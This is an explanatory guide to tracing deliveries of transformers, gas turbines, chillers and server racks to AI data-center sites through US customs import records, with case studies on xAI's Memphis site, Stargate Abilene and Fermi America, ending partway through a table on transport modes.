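# Tracing deliveries of transformers, turbines and server racks to data-center sites

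## The equipment a data center needs and how it reaches the site

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The computers need a large, steady supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the site must remove. A site therefore cannot open until certain heavy or costly equipment has arrived: transformers, cooling units, racks of AI chips (also called accelerators) and, at many sites, gas turbines that generate power on site. Most of this equipment comes from factories hundreds or thousands of miles away. Some of it leaves public traces on the way, such as an entry in a customs database, a road permit, a line in a manufacturer's earnings report or a photograph in a county newspaper. Tracing deliveries means collecting these traces and using them to infer which site is under construction and how soon it will run.

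Several groups do this work or pay for it. Researchers want to know how much computing power exists and who holds it, because the computation that goes into leading AI models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a private counterpart, a model that the firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Investors and journalists often want to know whether an announced project is real. In April 2026, only a third of the 12 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity planned for the year was under construction, according to Sightline Climate data cited in *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a report by the trade advocacy group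 Coalition for Prosperous America. Governments also have security reasons. An executive order on foreign grid equipment, in the Federal Register (2026), lists data centers and AI among the causes of the country's growing dependence on reliable power.

Satellite images and building permits are the usual sources for this work, but they miss a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

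### From the power line to the chip

Power lines run at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, which reduces the heat lost in the wire. A chip needs a very large current at under one volt, so the electrical equipment on a site lowers the voltage in steps.

The voltage first drops at the substation, a yard of transformers, switches and overhead conductors beside the site. There a large power transformer, an oil-filled machine that often weighs hundreds of tons, takes in power at perhaps 138 to 345 kilovolts (kV) and delivers it at roughly 13 to 35 kV. Cables carry the power to the switchgear, rows of metal cabinets whose breakers divide the supply among the buildings and cut off a circuit when something fails. Smaller transformers at each building lower the voltage to 480 volts.

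A diagram in Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025) shows the rest of a traditional chain. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) bridges short interruptions, usually with batteries. Distribution units and busways carry 480-volt power along the rows of racks. A power supply in each rack converts it to 12 volts, and small regulators next to the chip reduce it to less than one volt. This part of the chain is changing, and McKinsey's *The shift to 800-volt DC at data centers* suggests that a move to 800-volt direct current could reduce demand for UPS units, floor distribution units and low-voltage switchgear. Anyone who estimates a new site's size by counting that equipment may therefore underestimate it. Even with 800-volt direct current, the grid voltage still has to be stepped down first.

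Some sites use gas turbines to generate their own power before they have a grid connection. A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air to spin a generator. The generator's output can go to the site's switchgear, or through a step-up transformer if the plant also connects to a high-voltage line. The plan for Stargate Abilene, the campus that the developer Crusoe is building in Texas for OpenAI, is to use on-site gas power first and grid power later. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages. Plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them, according to Epoch AI.

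Ratings along this chain use different units and measure power at different points, and confusing them can throw an estimate off by a third. A transformer's rating is in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data-center load are roughly equal to megawatts (MW). A turbine's nameplate capacity is its output under standard conditions, before allowing for losses, spare units and hot weather. IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at about 1.3 times IT power.

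A data center with 100 MW of IT power needs about 130 MW at the substation. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene uses 147 MW of total facility power. Dividing by 1.4, the group's default peak ratio of facility power to IT power for operators other than hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), gives 105 MW of IT power. The equipment counts below are for 100 MW of IT power, or roughly one Abilene building.

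### How the heat gets out

Fans and air conditioners can cool an ordinary server rack, which draws about 10 kilowatts (kW). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard AI rack, draws over 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at that density, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

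Data centers then release the heat outdoors in two ways, according to Epoch AI. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that pulls outside air across its hot coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

Either way, the last machine stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it, but identifying it is harder. When Epoch AI first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. A delivery document with the model number would have prevented the mistake.

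### Large power transformers

The US trade order on South Korean transformers classes units of 60 MVA or more as large. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024) reproduces a table of typical sizes from a 2014 Energy Department report. A 75 MVA unit that connects a generator to a 115 kV line weighs about 110 tons. A 300 MVA unit that steps 230 kV down to 115 kV weighs about 170 tons and measures 27 by 21 by 25 feet. The heaviest in the table, a 750 MVA unit for 765 kV lines, weighs 410 tons.

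These figures differ from those on freight documents in two ways. The weights are in US tons of 2,000 pounds, while shipping papers normally use kilograms (170 tons is about 154,000 kilograms). The dimensions are those of the installed machine, and one 500 MVA unit in the table is 45 feet wide, too wide for any railroad. Makers ship the core and windings in their tank and usually send the radiators, the bushings (the tall insulators on top) and the oil separately. The main load is therefore lighter and smaller than the table suggests, and one transformer can arrive in several shipments.

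A site with 100 MW of IT power needs about 130 MVA of transformer capacity in service. If the owner wants the site to carry its full load with one transformer out, two 150 MVA units or three 75 MVA units would be enough.

South Korea is a major source. Its three leading firms are HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung Heavy Industries and LS Electric, and about 65% of HD Hyundai Electric's order backlog is for North American projects, according to Transformer Technology's *U.S. Data Center Boom Drives Record Q1 for Korean Power Equipment Makers* (2026). US utilities have largely avoided Chinese makers, but data centers have turned to them for units of 100 MVA and above to shorten the wait, according to an analyst quoted in Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*. An August 2026 executive order may reduce that trade. According to Fox Business' *Trump order could force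 US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*, the order lets the Energy Department restrict equipment from particular suppliers rather than imposing a blanket ban, and the department has 120 days to publish rules. Wood Mackenzie considers it unclear how far, if at all, the order applies to data centers.

Several firms also build large transformers in the United States, including Hitachi Energy, Delta Star, Prolec-GE Waukesha, Pennsylvania Transformer Technology and Hyosung's American subsidiary. Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, reports that a Mississippi plant will make transformers rated from 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230 kV. One transformer at the top of that range could supply a 100 MW block, and the finished unit would not pass through customs on its way to a US site.

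National trade totals are a poor guide to where a data center's equipment comes from. The Coalition for a Prosperous America ranks Mexico first among suppliers of transformers to the United States in 2025, with $6.3 billion, followed by China, Thailand and Japan. But those figures cover all of customs heading 8504, which also includes small transformers, chargers and computer power supplies. South Korea is not in the top four, although Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won* forecast record South Korean exports of the highest-voltage units to the United States that year.

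### Gas turbines

Data centers use two broad classes of turbine, which look quite different in transit. A heavy-duty turbine, the type used in large power stations, has a nameplate capacity of roughly 200 to 450 MW in its 60-hertz American version. It weighs about 200 to 350 tons and is about 35 to 40 feet long, and its generator is a second load of comparable weight. One machine can supply comfortably more than 100 MW of IT power. An aeroderivative turbine, which adapts an aircraft engine, produces about 30 to 60 MW. Its engine weighs only several tons, and the rest of the package travels in a handful of truckloads. A 100 MW block needs three to five of these running, plus at least one spare. These figures are approximate, and a tracker who knows the model can find exact ones in the maker's data sheet.

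The main makers of heavy-duty turbines are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power. The Italian firm Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market as demand outruns supply, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). GE Vernova builds its heavy-duty machines in Greenville, South Carolina, so many turbines for American sites never pass through a port. Siemens Energy's main gas turbine works is in Berlin, Mitsubishi Power's is in Takasago, Japan, and Ansaldo's is in Genoa.

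### Cooling units

A large air-cooled chiller is a long steel box with fans on top, about 40 feet by 8 feet, and weighs 10 to 16 tons. It removes roughly 1.5 to 2 MW of heat, so 100 MW of IT power needs about 60 to 80 chillers, not counting spares. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

Cooling towers are fewer and bigger. Epoch AI counted seven beside one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total of 210.5 MW, which is close to what a permit document implies. That is 30 MW per tower, or about four towers for 100 MW of IT power. Contractors normally assemble towers of that size on site from truckloads of parts, and the water-cooled chillers that go with them sit indoors.

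Carrier, Trane, Daikin, Johnson Controls and Vertiv are among the large makers of chillers, with factories in the United States, Mexico, Europe and Asia. Chillers are much less specific to AI than the other equipment here, since hospitals and airports buy similar machines.

### Accelerator racks

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and weighs about 1.4 metric tons. Schneider Electric's *The hidden power infrastructure behind AI* (2026) advertises a prefabricated pod that houses up to 42 racks at 132 kW each, or 5.5 MW per pod. At 132 kW per rack, 100 MW would run 660 to 760 racks, depending on how much power goes to network switches and other equipment outside the racks. Newer racks draw more power, so the same 100 MW would run fewer of them.

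Nvidia designs the most common racks, but Google and Amazon use their own chips in many of theirs. Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, assemble the racks. Mexico supplied 36% of US imports of servers and similar computing machines by value in 2025, Taiwan 34% and Vietnam 14%, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. The group also estimates that more than 95% of American servers are imported.

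| Equipment | Typical unit | Weight of one unit | Units per 100 MW of IT power | Where makers build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 75–300 MVA | 110–170 US tons installed | 2–3, with a spare | South Korea, China, United States and others |
| Gas turbine, heavy-duty | 200–450 MW | 200–350 tons, plus generator | Less than one | United States, Germany, Japan, Italy |
| Gas turbine, aeroderivative | 30–60 MW | Several truckloads | 3–5, plus spares | United States, Europe |
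| Air-cooled chiller | 1.5–2 MW of heat | 10–16 tons | 60–80, plus spares | United States, Mexico, Europe, Asia |
| Cooling tower | About 30 MW of heat | Arrives in parts | About 4 | Assembled on site |
| Accelerator rack | About 130 kW | 1.4 metric tons | 660–760 | Mexico, Taiwan, Vietnam |

### The order of arrival

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Crews clear and level the land, pour foundations and put up the frame and roof. Electrical work happens at the same time, because the substation has its own foundations and does not depend on the building. The large transformer can arrive once its concrete pad is ready, and it then needs some weeks of assembly, oil filling and testing. Its owner ordered it long before, because the average wait is now 128 weeks, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year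 Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Turbines follow a similar pattern on their own part of the site. Switchgear, diesel generators and chillers tend to arrive as crews enclose each building.

Server racks arrive last because they cannot run without power and cooling, dust harms them, and they lose value while they sit unused. They are by far the most expensive delivery. At the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes for servers and networking, filling a 100 MW block costs $2.6 billion. In its study of construction speeds, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for interior work, rack installation and networking. It sets a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

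A transformer delivery is therefore usually an early sign of a data center, and a delivery of server racks is usually a late one. But at a site that starts on gas turbines, such as Abilene, the transformers for the full grid connection may arrive after the first computers are running.

### From the factory to the site

The route depends on the equipment's weight. A transformer from HD Hyundai Electric's main plant in Ulsan, South Korea, goes to a nearby dock and crosses the Pacific on a ship with heavy cranes or as special cargo on an ordinary ship. At the American port, a crane moves it to a barge or a railcar. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, explains that the railcar must be unusual because a standard four-axle freight car puts about 35 tons per axle on the track, or 140 tons including the car itself. Heavier loads go on cars with 8, 12, 16 or even 36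 axles. One type, the Schnabel car, splits in two, and the cargo hangs between the halves as part of the structure.

Few data centers have a dock or a strong enough rail siding, so a large transformer nearly always travels the last miles by road, on a trailer with many axles. It is a superload, meaning a load so heavy or large that it needs its own permit, an approved route and usually an escort. Heavy-duty turbines travel the same way. A transformer from a US plant doesn't cross an ocean but still travels by rail and road, so the inland part of the route is the best place to look for it.

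Chillers travel on flatbed trucks and attract little notice, though they may be oversize. Racks travel in crates, commonly by air from Taiwan and by truck from Mexico, and a bystander can't tell what the crates hold. By weight alone, the 700 or so racks in a 100 MW block would fill about fifty ordinary trucks.

### Four kinds of trace and two questions

Outsiders tracing a delivery usually try customs records first. For each shipment, the carrier issues a bill of lading, which lists the sender, the receiver, the goods, their weight and the route. The carrier then declares its whole cargo to customs in a manifest compiled from these bills. The receiver named on the bill, called the consignee, may not be the final user, and is often a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. Smaller goods may move in a consolidated shipment, in which several owners' cargo shares one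 transport document. Customs entries also include an HS code, the international number for a type of goods. The code for the largest oil-filled transformers, 8504.23, starts at 10 MVA, so it covers many units far too small to supply a large AI site.

A freight sighting is any observation of the load in transit, such as a ship's position, a photograph of a Schnabel car or a superload permit. Company statements include equipment makers' order books and developers' announcements. They are the main public source on lead time, the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it. Local reports include newspaper stories, county meetings, road-closure notices and residents' posts.

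A tracker uses each trace to work out which site the equipment is for and how quickly that site is progressing, but some traces are more useful than others. Suppose a ship's manifest lists a 154,000-kilogram transformer from Ulsan, landed at Houston, with a freight forwarder as consignee. The tracker then knows the transformer's size and landing date, but it could be going almost anywhere in Texas. Three weeks later, the state issues a superload permit for a matching load bound for a county in West Texas. The county has a new data center, but it also has a wind farm and a utility substation, either of which could use the same transformer. A local photograph of the trailer at the data center's gate would confirm the destination, but not when the data center will open, because that depends on what else the site is still waiting for.

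## Searching sea import records for a site's equipment

A tracker can search years of customs records remotely. In the United States, the public records cover goods that arrive by ship. This makes them useful for tracing transformers, turbines and large generators, since few of these travel by air. A search works best when the tracker already knows which companies own, build or supply the site.

### What a bill of lading contains

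US customs releases 22 data items from each bill of lading in a ship's manifest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists them, and this table groups them by use.

| Items on the bill | Use to a tracker | Common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of lading number | Identifies the shipment | Two bills can cover the same goods |
| Carrier code | Shows which company issued the bill | It may be a freight forwarder, not the shipping line |
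| Vessel name, vessel country code, voyage number | Allow a check against the ship's movements | The country is the ship's flag, not the origin of the goods |
| Foreign port of lading | Shows where the goods boarded this ship | It may be a transfer port, far from the factory |
| Port of unlading, estimated arrival date | Date the landing | The site may be a thousand miles inland |
| Shipper name and address | Often the maker | It may be a trading company or forwarder |
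| Consignee name and address | Often the buyer | The address may be a headquarters |
| Notify party name and address | The party the carrier tells when the goods arrive | It is often a customs broker |
| Manifest quantity, manifest units, piece count | Number of packages | A package may be a whole machine or a box of bolts |
| Weight, weight unit | Usually the best clue to a machine's size | The weight includes packing |
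| Description of goods | May include a model, rating or order number | It can be as vague as "electrical appliances" |
| Container number, seal number | Link records of the same container | The largest transformers travel outside containers |

A sample bill in *Amazon Data Services Inc*, a page from the trade-data service Panjiva, shows how these items look. It lists 1,400 cartons weighing 19,881 kilograms that arrived at Long Beach, California, on January 26, 2025, for Amazon Data Services, the subsidiary that runs Amazon's data centers. The shipper was Western Digital Storage, with an address in Bangkok. Panjiva hides the description of the goods from non-subscribers, but the page gives a customs code for data-storage units, and the average weight of about 14 kilograms is plausible for a carton of disk drives.

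Panjiva lists Thailand as the drives' origin, presumably because of the shipper's address, but the carrier received them at Haiphong, in Vietnam, and loaded them at Shanghai. The consignee's address is Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The bill identifies the buyer and the landing date, but the drives could have gone to any Amazon data center in the United States.

This shipment also has two bill numbers. The shipping line issued a master bill to the freight forwarder, Expeditors International, and Expeditors issued a house bill for the goods inside the container. The house bill is usually more useful because it names the companies that sent and ordered the goods, while a master bill may name only forwarders.

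### Why the records are public and who sells them

Congress opened ship manifests to the public in 1984. The U.S. Code requires disclosure of the shipper, the consignee, the general character of the cargo, its weight, the number of packages, the ship and the ports. A company can ask customs to hide its name, but it must renew the request every two years. The public may not browse the manifests themselves, but anyone can buy the daily data from customs at the cost of production.

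Nearly everyone gets import records through a reseller. S&P Global owns two of the largest, Panjiva and PIERS. PIERS has US records back to 2003 and processed about 16 million bills of lading in 2023, according to S&P Global's *Access U.S. customs trade data through bill of lading search*. Panjiva sells individual shipment records along with information on each company's parent and subsidiaries, according to S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva*. ImportGenius offers US bills and customs data from more than 25 countries, according to its *Search global import and export records*. The firm also puts summary pages for many companies on the open web. Datamyne and ImportInfo are other options. A beginner can practice on Trademo's *US Imports Party Data*, which includes a sample of all records from ten days in September 2022.

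All these firms start from the same customs data, so a second reseller's record can expose a typing or coding error by the first, but it is not independent evidence that the goods arrived.

Sea import records become available fairly quickly. *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021), a Federal Reserve evaluation of Panjiva's records, found that a given day's imports were reasonably complete within 10 to 14 days. Records for a ship that docked last week may therefore still be incomplete, and a tracker who finds nothing should search again before drawing a conclusion.

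### What the bill lacks

The public data include no declared value. Resellers often estimate one by multiplying the weight by an average price from official trade statistics, but more than 60% of the records that Flaaen and colleagues examined lacked even an estimate. Such an estimate is of little use for a transformer because it adds no information about the shipment beyond its weight.

Sea import records have no official HS code. Customs asks the shipper for a description of the goods. Panjiva checks whether the shipper typed a code into that description and, if not, uses software to infer one from the words. PIERS also assigns its own codes. The results can be odd. Panjiva's top products for Amazon Data Services are "power," "towel," "panels," "racks" and "seismic." A code that the shipper typed is better evidence. For example, the description in one ImportGenius record for the Chinese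 maker Sunten Electric includes both the words "dry type transformer" and the matching code, 8504.34.

The public data also have no field for a delivery address. Importers give customs a ship-to party and a six-digit code in a separate security filing before the ship is loaded, but the freight company C.H. Robinson notes that these filings are exempt from disclosure.

Trade records from some other countries are more detailed. For India, Vietnam, Colombia and Peru, commercial databases draw on customs declarations, which usually include a tariff code and a declared value. These records can help trace equipment delivered to sites in those countries or exported from them to the United States. Export records can also reveal changes in shipments earlier than American import records. When India locked down in March 2020, Flaaen and colleagues found that shipments to the United States dropped immediately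 in Indian export data and about four weeks later in American import data.

Export records are harder to find for the most important suppliers. Panjiva's data covered 17 countries at the time of the study, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Its records of Chinese exports to the United States stop in March 2018. For a transformer from Ulsan or Shanghai, the American bill of lading is normally the only public customs record.

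### Customs codes for power and cooling equipment

HS codes are still useful as a filter, and readers of news reports based on customs data need to recognize them. The first six digits are international, and each country can add more. Transformer classes use kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and 1,000 kVA equal one MVA.

| HS code | Goods |
|---|---|
| 8504.21 | Liquid-filled transformers up to 650 kVA |
| 8504.22 | Liquid-filled transformers above 650 and up to 10,000 kVA |
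| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA |
| 8504.34 | Dry-type transformers above 500 kVA |
| 8504.40 | Static converters, including UPS units and power supplies |
| 8504.90 | Parts of transformers and converters |
| 8411.81 | Gas turbines up to 5,000 kW, other than jet and propeller engines |
| 8411.82 | Gas turbines above 5,000 kW, other than jet and propeller engines |
| 8411.99 | Parts of these gas turbines |
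| 8501.64 | Alternating-current generators above 750 kVA |
| 8502.13 | Diesel generator sets above 375 kVA |
| 8502.20 | Generator sets with spark-ignition engines, including most gas engines |
| 8502.39 | Other generator sets, including a gas turbine shipped with its generator |
| 8418.69 | Most liquid chillers |
| 8415.82 | Some cooling units that customs treats as air conditioners |

The smaller transformers beside each building typically fall under class 8504.22, and a substation's main transformer falls under 8504.23. Both classes cover a wide range of capacities. The largest unit in 8504.22 has about 15 times the capacity of the smallest, and 8504.23 has no upper limit.

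A turbine can appear under several codes. If the maker sends the turbine and generator separately, the turbine belongs under 8411.82 and the generator under 8501.64, but a complete set belongs under 8502.39. Casings and rotors that arrive in advance may count as parts. A search for 8411.82 alone can therefore miss all of a power plant's turbines.

### Running the search

Searching the customs data requires a list of names connected with the site, which has to be compiled from other sources. A large technology company often holds a data center through a limited liability company (LLC) whose name outsiders would not recognize. Deeds, leases, air and water permits, building permits and state company registers can reveal that name. The list should also include the landlord, the developer, the main contractors and every street address connected with the site. The links between companies that a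 data reseller provides can't replace this list because they may be missing for most companies. Flaaen and colleagues found that the identifier connecting Panjiva's records to S&P's other company data existed for only 10% to 15% of shippers and consignees.

These lists also go out of date. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses CTC Property LLC in Memphis, Tennessee, and an affiliate called MZX Tech LLC across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. MZX Tech is named in a notice of intent to sue from Earthjustice. In May 2026 an affiliate of SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, bought xAI's original Memphis building from its landlord for $185 million, according to CoStar News (2026). Anyone who follows the site now has to search for the SpaceX affiliate as well.

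The tracker searches the consignee and notify-party fields for each name on the list. The notify party matters most when the consignee is a bank or forwarder, because the real buyer may be listed there instead. The tracker then searches for each street address without a name, which can catch a contractor or affiliate that the list missed. A headquarters address, such as Amazon's in Seattle, doesn't identify a site, but some records are more specific. One Siemens Energy record gives a street address in Charlotte, North Carolina, and adds "Door 75." The tracker also searches the goods description and shipping marks for the town and project name, because delivery instructions sometimes appear there.

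If searching for the buyer's name produces nothing, the tracker can search by maker instead. Panjiva's *Tbea Shenyang Transformer Group Co* lists 108 US shipments from a major Chinese maker of large transformers. The customer on one September 2024 shipment is Conceptum Logistics Canada, whose name suggests a freight company rather than a user of transformers. A search for data-center companies would have missed that shipment, but the tracker still needs another way to learn where the transformer went. It makes sense to search for the maker's foreign subsidiaries and trading companies too. China's direct share of US transformer imports fell from 27% to 10% between 2020 and 2025, but the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, sees signs that some Chinese units now come through Southeast Asia.

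Searches of the goods description need several wordings, such as "oil immersed," "three phase," "power transformer," "gas turbine," "genset" and "chiller," as well as likely model numbers. The results can be misleading. An ImportGenius page for GE Power Conversion India lists a November 2025 shipment of 444,000 kilograms, described as "power station," with no importer's name. This probably means an "inverter power station," which connects solar panels or batteries to the grid, rather than a gas plant, because the next entries on the page use that fuller term. The page gives Sri Lanka as the country of origin, probably because the cargo changed ships there.

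Bills of lading for equipment makers can also describe goods vaguely. ImportGenius' *Siemens Energy, Inc. (Gas And Power* includes a bill that lists the goods only as "electrical appliances as per invoice," but its shipping marks include a purchase-order number. Any other bills with that number are probably part of the same order, and a clearer description on one of them may indicate what the others cover.

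The next step is to group spelling variants of the company's name. That Siemens Energy page, with its missing bracket, covers 126 shipments. ImportGenius' *Siemens Energy Inc.Pg Gas Turbine* has 19 more, and ImportGenius' *Siemens Energy Inc., Gas Turbine* has three. Together these pages cover 148 shipments, while Panjiva's *Siemens Energy* groups 24,771 under one company. Variants also matter because a confidentiality request applies to a particular company name, so a shipment under a different spelling may remain visible. The original spelling should stay in its own column in case the grouping is wrong.

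Researchers have to remove duplicate records before adding up weights. An ImportGenius page shows a September 2025 shipment of gas-engine generators from the Italian firm AB Impianti to "AB ENERGY USA LLC," with 31 packages weighing 243,090 kilograms. The site's page for the supplier lists the same shipment as going to "AB ENERGY USA,LLC". The bill number shows that the two records describe one shipment, so adding them would give 486 metric tons of generators when only 243 arrived.

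Records with the same bill number may be duplicates, or they may cover parts of one consignment carried on different ships. Flaaen and colleagues found that a small share of records had the same number as another record, sometimes with a different arrival date. The tracker should compare the dates, weights and container numbers before deleting any records. A house bill and its master bill can also describe the same cargo, in which case only one should count toward the total.

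The tracker should save each record as it appeared, including the full goods description, the bill number, the reseller's name and the search date, because resellers revise company names and product codes. Having the bill number also makes it much easier for other people to check a claim.

### Chinese transformers for xAI in Memphis

The best-documented case is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* (November 2025) used Datamyne customs data to examine imports by CTC Property LLC. The company had received at least eight shipments of transformers from China since October 2024, totaling 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. The bills of lading described three-phase units filled with mineral oil.

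Local records connect CTC Property to Musk's company xAI, a link that the name doesn't reveal. In October 2024, Surrett's *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion* (2024) identified CTC Property as a California LLC affiliated with xAI, which was using it to lease the land. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) lists CTC Property LLC as the applicant for the Colossus Water Recycling Plant, at 3644 Riverport Road in Memphis. In a letter to Musk, Congressman Pallone (2026) cites a construction permit that the county health department issued to the company in July 2025.

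Together these documents leave little doubt that the transformers were for xAI and make Memphis by far the most likely destination. It is less certain which building they went to. The original data center is on Paul R. Lowry Road, but in March 2025 xAI also bought a property of about a million square feet on Tulane Road. The local television station WREG reported that property records name the Tulane Road buyer as "CTC Properties," so the same affiliate, or one with a nearly identical name, was involved at both sites.

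Oligarch Watch attributes the transformers to Colossus but doesn't give the addresses on the bills or the arrival date of each shipment, which would help identify the site each one was for. A transformer that landed in late 2024 was probably for the original site, because xAI did not yet own the one on Tulane Road. For later arrivals, a street address on the bill would be good evidence, though the company could have moved the equipment after delivery.

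The transformer ratings in the article almost certainly come from the customs classification, not from the rating plates of individual units. The article reports some units with capacities of 650 to 10,000 kVA and others above 10,000 kVA, which are exactly the limits of customs classes 8504.22 and 8504.23. A unit in the lower class might be a 2,500 kVA transformer for one section of a building, or a 10,000 kVA one. A unit in the upper class might be rated at 12 MVA or 300 MVA. The class itself could also be wrong if Datamyne assigned it, since US bills have no official HS code and shippers only sometimes volunteer one.

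The 1,069 packages are very unlikely to be 1,069 transformers. Together they weigh 2,218 tons, an average of about 2.1 tons each. An oil-filled transformer just above 650 kVA weighs roughly two to three tons, so nearly every package would have to hold one of the smallest units in the lower kVA class. But some of the units were above 10,000 kVA, and those weigh many times more.

If the shipments included only 20 larger transformers at 50 tons each, those would weigh 1,000 tons, and the other 1,049 packages would average about 1.2 tons, less than even the smallest transformer in the lower class. Many of the packages must therefore have held radiators, bushings, oil or other parts. The number of transformers could be from a few dozen to several hundred. Even a rough estimate of capacity from the total weight requires further assumptions about the mix of sizes.

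The eight bills of lading would considerably narrow down what the equipment is. A single piece of 90,000 kilograms would be a large power transformer. If a bill listed 40 pieces of seven tons each, that would suggest transformers for buildings, rated around 2,500 kVA. The shipper's name would probably lead to a manufacturer, whose catalog would give the weight of each model.

The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* later gave much the same account. It added that the transformers came from Shanghai, which may refer to the port rather than the factory. The article relies on Oligarch Watch's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also reported that xAI's only response was "Legacy Media Lies," which doesn't identify any error in the findings.

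Oligarch Watch notes that xAI had also publicized a purchase from Hyosung HICO, the American arm of the South Korean maker. Hyosung HICO's factory is in Memphis, so a transformer made there could travel across town to the data center without a bill of lading in any customs database. If the 2,218 tons of Chinese shipments include no duplicates, that total is best read as a minimum for the affiliate's transformer purchases over that period.

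### Generators and turbines in Texas

Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate's Permits*, an investigation of Stargate Abilene, relied less on import records. It started from a Texas air permit that lists 62 emergency generators for the campus, including 34 Caterpillar units and 28 under the name Baudouin, a French engine brand owned by China's Weichai Group. At 2.8 MW each, the Baudouin units would provide about 78 MW of backup power.

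The permit already identified the site, the brand and the number of machines, so Hunterbrook used trade data to look for their supplier. It found that Baudouin and Weichai had shipped engines and spare parts to the United States but no complete generator sets for data centers, so another company was probably turning the engines into finished generators. Hunterbrook identified two candidates that sell such sets to data centers, Generac of the United States and IGSA Power of Mexico.

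The trade data could not show which of them had the order. Weichai's shipments to the United States had risen sharply, but engines shipped to a generator factory could end up with any of its customers. IGSA could also build sets in Mexico and truck them to Texas, in which case the finished machines would not appear in US sea import records. The best clue came from a phone call in which an IGSA representative recognized the name Crusoe, the developer of the campus, and mentioned "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8" in connection with an order. The company on the air permit has a similar name, Abilene DC 1, LLC. Hunterbrook concluded from this that IGSA appeared to be supplying at least some of the units.

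The article's main argument, however, was about Generac, which it expected to dominate later sales of Baudouin generators. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund held Generac shares and stood to gain if they rose. That is a reason to treat the forecast more cautiously than the evidence about Abilene, though it doesn't undermine the permit, which anyone can read. The generators had apparently not arrived when the article appeared, since drone footage from February 19, 2026, showed empty ground at their planned location.

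A single turbine order can be spread over many records. Fermi America, which is developing a power and data-center campus called Project Matador near Amarillo, received six Siemens Energy SGT-800 industrial gas turbines of about 60 MW each, with their generators, at the Port of Houston. According to Modern Power Systems, the equipment came on seven ships from four countries, and moving it to the site would take more than 400 truckloads, with at least 36 oversize or heavy lifts. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Fermi America Receives Siemens Gas Turbines at Port of Houston* reports more than 160 containers.

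Fermi America announced this delivery of six SGT-800 turbines itself, but the case still shows what a tracker should expect to find in import records. The equipment came on seven ships, which means at least seven bills of lading and probably many more, with parts from several factories under different shippers' names. Counting bills or containers would give the wrong number of turbines. It is safer to look for the few very heavy pieces, count the turbine bodies and generators separately, and check that the two counts match. Siemens Energy builds the SGT-800 in Finspång, Sweden, so a search limited to its German companies could miss the turbines.

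## What import records leave out and who can see the rest

A data center can receive equipment every week without its owner's name ever appearing in US sea import records. Some of the equipment comes by air or over land, some never crosses a border, and some arrives by ship under another company's name. These gaps differ greatly in size, so a search that finds nothing is little evidence that no server racks were delivered, but stronger evidence that no 300 MVA transformer arrived from South Korea.

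The best measurements come from Flaaen and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who evaluated Panjiva's records. They first checked the records against official trade statistics. They set Panjiva's counts of shipments and containers, and the Census Bureau's value of containerized imports by sea, to 100 in 2009 and found that they moved closely together up to 2021. This is reassuring, but a comparison of trends would not reveal a constant share of missing bills. It also provides little evidence about the largest transformers, which travel outside containers.

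### Cargo that arrives by air, truck or train

Ships carried nearly half of US imports by value in 2019. The rest came by air, truck, train or pipeline, and none of it is in the public US shipment records. The split depends heavily on the country of origin, as these 2019 figures from Flaaen and colleagues show.

| Imports from | By ship | By air | Other, mostly over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 9% | 2% | 89% |
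| Canada | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| China | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Japan | 72% | 25% | 4% |
| Germany | 52% | 40% | 8% |

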